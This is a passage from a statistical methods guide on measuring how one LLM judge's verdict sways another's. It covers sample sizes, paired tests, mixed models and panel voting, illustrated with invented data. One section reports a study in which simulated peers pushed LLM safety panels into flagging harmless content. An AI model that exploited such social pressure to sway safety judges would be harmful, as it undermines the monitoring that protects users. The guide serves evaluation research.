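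The ICML 2020 trial shows how much these distinctions matter. Stelmakh and colleagues compared 755 papers with a 21% acceptance rate and 789 with a 25% rate. The standard error of the difference is:

√(0.21 × 0.79/755 + 0.25 × 0.75/789) = 0.021

Multiplying by 2.8 gives a detectable effect of about 6 points for the requests to reviewers. The requests changed who opened the discussion on only about 44% of papers, so if they acted only through the choice of opener, the detectable effect of changing the opener is about 14 points.

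The 90% interval for the effect of the requests runs from about −7 points to about zero. The trial therefore fails an equivalence test with a 5-point margin, which would have needed about 1,200 papers per group. But herding predicts a positive difference, and the interval is almost entirely below zero, so the trial is better evidence against herding than against an effect of any kind.

### Recommended sizes

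The sample sizes below assume accept-or-reject verdicts, 80% power, a two-sided 5% significance level (or the equivalence test just described) and one main comparison. Unless the table states otherwise, they also assume that B judges each reply once per condition in a fresh context, that the replies are unrelated, and that 15% of them are discordant. If 30% are discordant in a pilot, the sample sizes that depend on this percentage double.

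| Question | Further assumptions | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Does seeing A's verdict change B's acceptance rate by 10 points? | None | 120 replies |
| By 5 points? | None | 470 replies |
| By 2 points? | None | 2,950 replies |
| By 5 points, with five replies per customer? | Correlation of 0.1 in A's influence | 660 replies from 132 customers |
| By 5 points, for each of eight judges? | Bonferroni correction | 770 replies, shared by all judges |
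| By 5 points, if B can judge each reply only once? | Acceptance rates of 25% and 30% | 1,250 replies per group |
| Does B reverse more often after A disagrees than on an unexposed repeat? | Rates of 30% and 18%, with unrelated reversals | 200 disagreements |
| Does A's name matter more when A gives a reason? | 20-point interaction, one request per reply | 670 replies |
| The same, with a smaller interaction? | 10 points | 2,700 replies |
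| Is A's net effect smaller than 5 points? | True effect of zero | 515 replies |
| Is it smaller than 2 points? | True effect of zero | 3,200 replies |
| Does a visible tally change how long chains of verdicts end? | Difference of one standard deviation between chains | 17 chains per condition |

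## Analyzing the experiment and reporting how far influence moved the result

Suppose the earphone shop has tried the ladder of messages on judge B. A staff member first labeled 400 chatbot replies as good or bad, and B's isolated verdict was correct on 320 of them. B then judged each reply again four times, always in a fresh context and always starting from the same stored first verdict. One request had no message, and the other three had a message that opposed B's first verdict. These (invented) results came back:

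| What B read | Harmful reversals, of 320 | Beneficial reversals, of 80 | All reversals | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 14 | 10 | 24 (6%) | 79% |
| Unattributed score | 30 | 10 | 40 (10%) | 75% |
| Judge A's verdict | 48 | 20 | 68 (17%) | 73% |
| A's verdict with reasons | 64 | 52 | 116 (29%) | 77% |

Final accuracy is 320 minus the harmful reversals plus the beneficial ones, divided by 400. With reasons, that is (320 − 64 + 52)/400, or 77%.

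Adding reasons to the bare verdict produced the largest increase in reversals, 12 percentage points, and raised accuracy by 4 points. On net, 32 of the 48 extra reversals corrected a mistake and 16 created one. B's final accuracy was still below its initial 80%. B reversed 65% of its wrong verdicts and 20% of its correct ones, which is a ratio of 3.25. A judge that starts at 80% accuracy needs a ratio of 4 to break even.

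The share of reversals that did harm is easy to misread unless it is compared with the share that random reversals would produce. With reasons, 55% of reversals did harm, but a judge that reversed its verdicts at random would have a share of 80%, because 80% of its first verdicts were correct. Tang and Lin give the same caution about their own finding that 70% of 1,887 reversals went from correct to wrong.

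A contradicted B every time, as in Tang and Lin's experiment, so A was right on only 20% of replies. At the same reversal rates, A's reasons would raise accuracy on any set of replies where B's initial accuracy is below about 76% (3.25/4.25).

### Testing the differences

B judged the same 400 replies in every condition, so the tests should compare each reply with itself. This requires knowing how the reversals overlap, which the totals above don't show. Suppose the overlaps are as follows, with 95% intervals in brackets:

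| Part added to the message | Reversed only with it | Reversed only without it | Change in reversals (points) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The score | 28 | 12 | +4 (1 to 7) | −4 (−7 to −1) |
| A's name | 44 | 16 | +7 (3 to 11) | −2 (−6 to 2) |
| The reasons | 70 | 22 | +12 (7 to 17) | +4 (−1 to 9) |

McNemar's test on the two middle columns gives p = 0.017 for the score and p < 0.001 for the name and for the reasons. In its plan, the shop chose the effect of A's name as its main comparison, so that is the only one of these results that doesn't need a correction for multiple testing.

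The accuracy test uses the same replies but sorts them by which of B's verdicts was correct. Adding reasons changed B's verdict on 92 replies. B was correct on 54 of these only with the reasons and on 38 only without them, which gives p = 0.12. The experiment shows clearly that reasons change B's verdicts, but it is only weak evidence that they recover accuracy.

Tang and Lin's results show why a report should include both effects. In their main experiment, the expert label raised reversals by about 5 points for both Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. It lowered accuracy by 3.8 points for Llama, while Mistral's loss of 0.9 points was indistinguishable from zero. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the label lowered reversals by 1.9 points and raised accuracy by 2.4.

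A permutation test extends the logic of McNemar's test to more than two readings. If no message had any effect, every reading would be just another repeat, so it wouldn't matter which label each of a reply's verdicts carried. Lukassen and colleagues shuffle the labels within each item 10,000 times and count how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one.

For the intervals, the experimenter can resample the replies:

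1. draw 400 replies at random from the 400, allowing repeats, and keep all of a reply's verdicts together;
2. recalculate every rate, difference and ratio;
3. do this 10,000 times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

If several replies come from one customer, the resampling should draw customers rather than individual replies. The method is useful for quantities whose intervals have no simple formula, such as the ratio of 3.25, which has an interval from about 2.5 to 4.3. That interval includes the break-even ratio of 4, so reading A's reasons may have left B's accuracy unchanged. B's accuracy after reading them was 3 points below that of its first verdicts, with an interval from −8 to +2. After B saw only A's verdict, its accuracy was 7 points below that of its first verdicts (−11 to −3), which is a clear loss.

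Resampling replies estimates the uncertainty in a result about replies in general. If the shop cares only about these 400, the choice of replies is not a source of error, and the only uncertainty comes from B's variation between runs. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make this distinction for benchmarks in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by NIST, the US standards agency. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, two models may differ significantly on a fixed set of questions but not on the wider population the questions came from. Most claims about influence are about the wider population, and those reporting the result should say so.

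### A mixed model of the reversals

The paired tests are enough for one judge and four messages. A regression model is more useful once the experiment has several judges, unequal numbers of readings, or other variables to account for. For the shop's data it could be:

log-odds of reversal = baseline + score + name + reasons + wrong + (score + name + reasons) × wrong + reply

The score term applies to all three messages, the name term to the last two, and the reasons term only to the last. The "wrong" term applies to replies that B first judged incorrectly. The reply term is a random effect, meaning each reply gets its own shift, drawn from a bell curve whose width the model estimates. It accounts for the similarity among B's verdicts on the same reply.

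Without the reply term, eight coefficients describe eight reversal rates and fit them exactly:

| Term | Estimate | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −3.08 | B reverses 4.4% of correct verdicts with no message |
| Score | +0.82 | Multiplies the odds of abandoning a correct verdict by 2.3 |
| Name | +0.53 | Multiplies them by a further 1.7 |
| Reasons | +0.35 | Multiplies them by a further 1.4 |
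| Wrong | +1.14 | With no message, the odds of reversal are 3.1 times as high for wrong verdicts |
| Score × wrong | −0.82 | The score has no effect on wrong verdicts |
| Name × wrong | +0.31 | The name multiplies the odds by 1.4 times as much for wrong verdicts |
| Reasons × wrong | +1.37 | Reasons multiply the odds by 3.9 times as much for wrong verdicts |

The last row shows that reasons barely raised the odds that B would abandon a correct verdict but more than quintupled the odds that it would abandon a wrong one. We would expect this if B could tell A's good arguments from its bad ones.

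B was probably less sure of the verdicts it got wrong, which could explain the result instead. Lukassen and colleagues' model of changed verdicts includes a term for the judge's confidence in its original verdict. They studied typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. In most of their tests, irrelevant cues changed 30% of the verdicts given with a probability below 0.6 and 3% of those above 0.9. Each additional 0.1 of confidence roughly halved the odds of a change. The shop could estimate B's confidence from repeated isolated readings and add it to its own model, along with its interaction with reasons. If the reasons × wrong term then shrinks to zero, B was easier to move when it was wrong because it was less sure.

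Adding the reply term makes the other coefficients larger, because they now describe the odds for a single reply, whereas averaging over easy and hard replies flattens the curve. If the standard deviation between replies is 1.5, the coefficients grow by about a third even though B's reversal rates are unchanged. A report should therefore convert the results back to percentages.

With several judges, the model needs to separate what a message does to all of them from what it does to each. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses this form for judges that choose between two candidates:

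log-odds that judge j picks the first candidate for item i in condition c = aⱼqᵢ + bⱼ + δ_c + κⱼ_c + noise

Here q is the preference the judges share on that item, a is how strongly a judge responds to that preference, and b is the judge's general lean toward one candidate. The shared effect of the condition is δ, and κ is the judge's departure from it. If judges move in opposite directions, δ can be zero while the κ values are large, so a report should give both.

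Ratings from 1 to 5 need an ordinal model, like the one Guerra and colleagues fitted. In *Skewed Score*, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) work through examples from the UK AI Security Institute, using simulated data. They code the two kinds of grader as +1 and −1, so the difference between the graders is twice the coefficient, which is easy to miss. They also suggest setting a range of effects too small to matter, and calling two graders practically equivalent if the whole interval for their difference falls inside that range.

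Analysts also have to choose the random effects. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), which studies how group discussion changes models' moral ratings, compares three versions of its statistical model. One gives each dilemma its own baseline, another also lets the effect of repetition vary by dilemma, and the third gives each repetition its own baseline as well. For the shop, if B reads each message several times, it would be worth letting the effect of reasons vary by reply.

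A mixed model relies on more assumptions than the paired tests, but NIST reports that such models give narrower intervals when they describe the data well. If the model and the paired tests lead to different conclusions, the experimenter should find out why before reporting either.

### Why the increments aren't shares

It would be natural to report that anchoring caused 4 points of the extra reversals, conformity 7 and persuasion 12, and that persuasion was therefore responsible for 52% of A's influence. The same data support several other percentages:

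| How the experimenter measures influence | Score | Name | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reversals, in points | 17% | 30% | 52% |
| All reversals, in log-odds | 30% | 33% | 37% |
| Harmful reversals only, in points | 32% | 36% | 32% |
| Beneficial reversals only, in points | 0% | 24% | 76% |

All of these rows are correct, but the shares depend on which reversals count and on the scale. They would also have been different if the messages had added reasons before the name. Shares make no sense for accuracy, because the three changes were −4, −2 and +4 points.

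Guerra and colleagues split the difference between plain text and statements from named people into repetition, attribution and authority. On ARC-Challenge, these parts are +0.022, −0.149 and half of −0.041, which sum to the total of −0.148 after rounding. This agreement can make the breakdown look more meaningful than it is. The parts always add up to the total because they come from subtracting one average from the next, and they would do so even if the three factors worked only in combination.

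Shares are even riskier to report when they come from adding a variable to a regression. Awuni and colleagues found that judges favored answers from their own model family. When they added a measure of how predictable each answer's text was to the judge, the family coefficient fell 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. They don't claim that predictability causes 61% of the preference. Adding any term to a logistic model can change the other coefficients, and some common cause could make an answer both more predictable and more appealing. Estimating the causal share would require varying predictability while keeping quality fixed.

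The shop can safely say only that adding reasons to a message that already had A's name and verdict raised reversals by 12 points.

### Movement that totals hide

Gross movement is the share of verdicts that changed, and net movement is what remains in the total after opposite changes cancel. To calculate both, readers need a transition table. This is the one for messages with reasons, assuming that half of the 400 replies were good:

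| Reply | B's isolated verdict | Kept it | Reversed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Accept | 141 | 24 |
| Good | Reject | 7 | 28 |
| Bad | Accept | 21 | 24 |
| Bad | Reject | 115 | 40 |

B reversed 116 verdicts, so gross movement was 29%. Acceptances rose from 210 to 230, a net movement of 5 percentage points. The table shows that accepted good replies rose from 165 to 169 and accepted bad ones from 45 to 61, so 16 of the 20 extra acceptances were for replies that the shop wouldn't want to send.

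Some verdicts change even without a message, so a report needs to give that rate alongside the total change. Subtracting the rate, 6% here, leaves an effect of 4 points for the score (interval 1 to 7), 11 for A's named verdict (7 to 15) and 23 for the verdict with reasons (18 to 28). Lukassen and colleagues count an effect as a bias only if the lower end of its interval is above 5 points. By that standard, the two messages with A's name clearly matter, but the bare score might not.

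Failing to subtract the verdict changes that also occur on plain repetition can reverse a comparison between judges. Lukassen and colleagues' typed decision models gave nearly the same verdict every time, while ordinary judges were less consistent. By the raw share of changed verdicts, the median typed model looked more robust than the median 2026 language model in eight of eleven tests. After Lukassen and colleagues subtracted the changes that occurred on repetition, it looked more robust in only three.

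Noise also varies by question. In Yagubyan's pairwise tests, more than a quarter of questions had the same winner in all 50 runs, while one had a minority verdict 56% of the time. A pull of 11 points could therefore mean a small effect on every reply or a large effect on borderline replies. Breaking down the results by B's initial consistency would show which.

Subgroups are worth examining in the same way. In Tang and Lin's data, the expert label raised Claude Sonnet 4's reversals by 2.6 points overall but lowered them by 2.5 points on the medical and scientific questions, so the overall increase came entirely from the legal questions.

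The report should state whether any decision changed. Suppose half of the 400 replies came from the old chatbot and half from the new one. In isolation, B accepted 108 of the old one's replies and 102 of the new one's. After reading A's reasons, it accepted 112 and 118, so the winner changed. Each lead is 3 percentage points with a standard error of about 5, so neither result would justify choosing a chatbot. The 6-point swing toward the new chatbot has an interval from about −4 to +16, so a report that said only "influence changed the winner" would be misleading, though true.

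### From one judge to the panel

How far an individual judge moves can be a poor guide to how far the panel's decision moves. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu (2026) had six open models decide whether content was unsafe, first alone and then after reading lines from six simulated peers. The peers either abstained or all gave the wrong label. The panel flagged an item if at least four of the six models did.

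| Harmless items wrongly flagged | Average judge | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 36.4% | 21.6% |
| After six peers abstained | 56.5% | 43.0% |
| After six peers said "unsafe" | 87.5% | 100% |

Voting lowered the false-alarm rate in the first two rows but raised it in the third. If six judges each err 87.5% of the time, at least four will err together on 97% of items even if their mistakes are unrelated. For harmful content, voting lowered the miss rate. Peers with the wrong label raised the average judge's miss rate from 8.2% to 22.1%, but the panel's only from 6.3% to 7.7%. The judges' averages alone would therefore understate the damage to the panel's verdicts on harmless items and overstate it on harmful ones.

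The peers added 78 points to the panel's false alarms compared with the isolated verdicts. The middle row shows that 21 of those points appeared when the peers said nothing of substance, so the wrong label and its wording added the other 57. A report should include both baselines, because the comparison with isolated verdicts describes what happens to a panel in use, and the comparison with the middle row comes closer to the cause.

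The shop's experiment with opposing messages can't show how its panel behaves, since real judges often agree. Suppose the shop therefore also has judges A, B and C confer about the same 400 replies in all six speaking orders, with these results:

| | Isolated | After conferring |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C correct | 78%, 80%, 76% | 81%, 82%, 80% |
| All three agree | 61% | 79% |
| Majority correct | 84% | 85% |

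The judges agree far more often after conferring, but the panel is hardly more accurate. Its majority decision changed on 9% of replies. Some of those changes may be noise, so the analysis should also compare the majority decisions from two sets of isolated verdicts, which in this example differed on 5% of replies. Conferring therefore changed the decision about 4 percentage points more often than repeating the isolated verdicts did.

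The report lists the order contrast separately. Suppose that, among replies A accepted in isolation, B accepts 74% when the order is A, B, C and 68% when B speaks first. The contrast is 6 percentage points, with an interval from 1 to 11. A contrast of zero would not have ruled out influence, as the ICML 2020 trial illustrated.

A report of agreement also needs an interval and, ideally, an explanation of why the judges disagreed. Dubois and colleagues simulate new sets of ratings from their fitted model and calculate the agreement in each set, which gives a range instead of a single number. The model can also show whether the judges disagreed because of noise or because one was consistently harsher. If conferring only moves a harsh judge's scores closer to the others', adjusting for that judge's usual severity might have the same effect without any discussion.

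### Comparing conferring with a change of judges

Is it a lot for conferring to change 9% of decisions? One useful comparison is with the choice of judges, which panels' designers often treat as a detail. Awuni and colleagues measured how many pairwise outcomes changed relative to a panel with one judge from each of four model families:

| Change to the panel | Outcomes that changed |
|---|---|
| One judge shares a family with one of the candidates | 18.5% (interval 16.4% to 20.8%) |
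| One family removed | 2.2% to 13.4% |
| Only Qwen judges | 22.1% |
| Only Gemma judges | 58.3% |

The Gemma figure mostly reflects position bias, because Gemma usually preferred whichever answer came first. The other figures are a more reasonable basis for comparison. By that comparison, the shop's 9% is well within the change that dropping a judge might produce, and is about half of the 18.5%.

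The scale is rough because Awuni and colleagues counted winners and ties between pairs of answers, many of them close, whereas the shop counts acceptances. They also had to compare their average same-family advantage of 6.7 points with gaps on a leaderboard that wasn't theirs, AlpacaEval 2.0. The advantage was larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbors in the top ten, where the median gap was 1.1 points, but they note that the two quantities are different.

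The shop can get a better comparison from its own data. It can collect isolated verdicts from a fourth judge, D, on the same 400 replies, replace each member of the panel with D in turn, and count the changed decisions. If replacing C changes 12% of the decisions, the choice of the third judge matters more than whether the judges confer. Rewording the prompt is another easy comparison. Yagubyan found that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority winner in 25% of the cases tested.

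### Which result should be the headline

A panel that confers has two results, and someone has to decide which goes in the abstract or on the leaderboard.

The case for reporting the isolated result is that each verdict reflects only the item and one judge. Readers can therefore work out how much weight to give the judges' agreement, and a bad message can't spread through the panel. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used isolated judges. Three models from different companies independently scored ten systems' diagnoses for 300 patients without knowing which system had produced them, and the final score was the average of the three. The researchers also compared the jury with 300 scores from expert panels and found that it was consistently stricter, which they could then correct for.

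Some evidence suggests that isolated panels are also more consistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* measured how often judges contradicted themselves when comparing pairs of answers. Combining three models' separate verdicts reduced contradictions by 2% to 13% compared with the best of the three alone. A debate among personas of a single small model, Qwen3-4B, increased them by 158% on easy comparisons and 69% on hard ones. With the larger Qwen3-30B, debate increased contradictions by 45% on easy comparisons but reduced them by 20% on hard ones. The comparison is a little unfair to debate, because the panels combined three different models and each debate used only one.

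The case for reporting the result after discussion is strong when conferring is part of the product. If the shop will let its judges confer before they block a reply, customers will be affected by the verdicts reached after discussion, and a score from judges working alone would measure a system that nobody uses. Discussion can also bring in facts that a judge missed.

In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026) argue from experience that AI graders should discuss their scores, and write that their council of three models was useless without deliberation. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 graded transcripts of students' oral exams at New York University, then read one another's scores and reasons and revised their own. In the first class of 36 students, the three models gave identical scores on 29% of the rubric's dimensions before discussion and 74%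 after. In the second class of 37, that share rose from 49% to 86%.

Ipeirotis and Rizakos's numbers support a weaker conclusion. In the first class, Gemini's average grade was 16.3 out of 20, GPT-5's was 13.7 and Claude's was 13.0. After discussion, Gemini's fell by 1.3 points, while Claude's rose by 0.9 and GPT-5's by 0.3. Discussion may have made individual students' grades more accurate, but the average of all three models stayed at about 14.3, so averaging their isolated scores would have given the class the same mean. Ipeirotis and Rizakos interpret the transcripts as real reasoning because the models cited what students had said, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out anchoring. Grades from human examiners who hadn't seen the models' scores would be a better test than agreement among the models.

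A benchmark, leaderboard or safety assessment should lead with the isolated result and report the discussed result next to it. The discussed result should lead when people will use the panel itself, or when labels from outside the panel show that conferring makes it more accurate. In the shop's example, the gain was 1 point, which is too little to justify giving up independent verdicts. Experimenters should put their rule for choosing the lead result in the plan, because anyone who chooses after seeing both results can pick the more flattering one.

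### A model results paragraph

The shop could report its experiment like this:

Judge B gave isolated verdicts on 400 replies and was correct on 320 (80%). It then judged each reply again under four conditions, with either no message or one of three messages opposing its first verdict. In the planned main comparison, adding judge A's name to an unattributed verdict raised reversals from 10% to 17% (difference 7 points, 95% interval 3 to 11, McNemar p < 0.001). Reversals were 6% with no message and 29% when the message included reasons, a difference of 23 points (18 to 28). With reasons, B reversed 64 correct and 52 wrong verdicts and ended at 77% accuracy, 3 points below its first verdicts (−8 to +2). Its acceptance rate rose by 5 points. In a separate run, judges A, B and C conferred in all six speaking orders. Unanimity rose from 61% to 79% and majority accuracy from 84% to 85%. The majority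 decision changed on 9% of replies, compared with 5% when the judges repeated their isolated verdicts. Among replies that A had accepted, B's acceptance rate was 6 points higher when B spoke just after A than when B spoke first (1 to 11). Intervals come from resampling replies.

### What each judge saw

The paragraph is hard to interpret without a record of the prompts. Guerra and colleagues recommend reporting what each judge saw and giving results for each judge separately, and Tang and Lin attach a card with the model, date and protocol to each estimate. A short version for judge B could be:

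| Record | Judge B's entry |
|---|---|
| Judge | Exact model version, dates of the run, temperature and other settings |
| Evidence | The customer's messages, the chatbot's reply and the returns policy |
| Correct answer | Not shown |
| B's own first verdict | Shown in all four conditions, without its reasons |
| Other judges' verdicts | None, or one verdict opposing B's, which the experimenter assigned |
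| Source label | None, or "Judge A" |
| Reasons | None, or two sentences that A wrote for the assigned verdict |
| Request to reconsider | The same wording in all four conditions |
| Order | One reply per request, with the message always after the reply |
| Other items and chat history | None |
| Unreadable outputs | Number in each condition, and how the analysis treated them |
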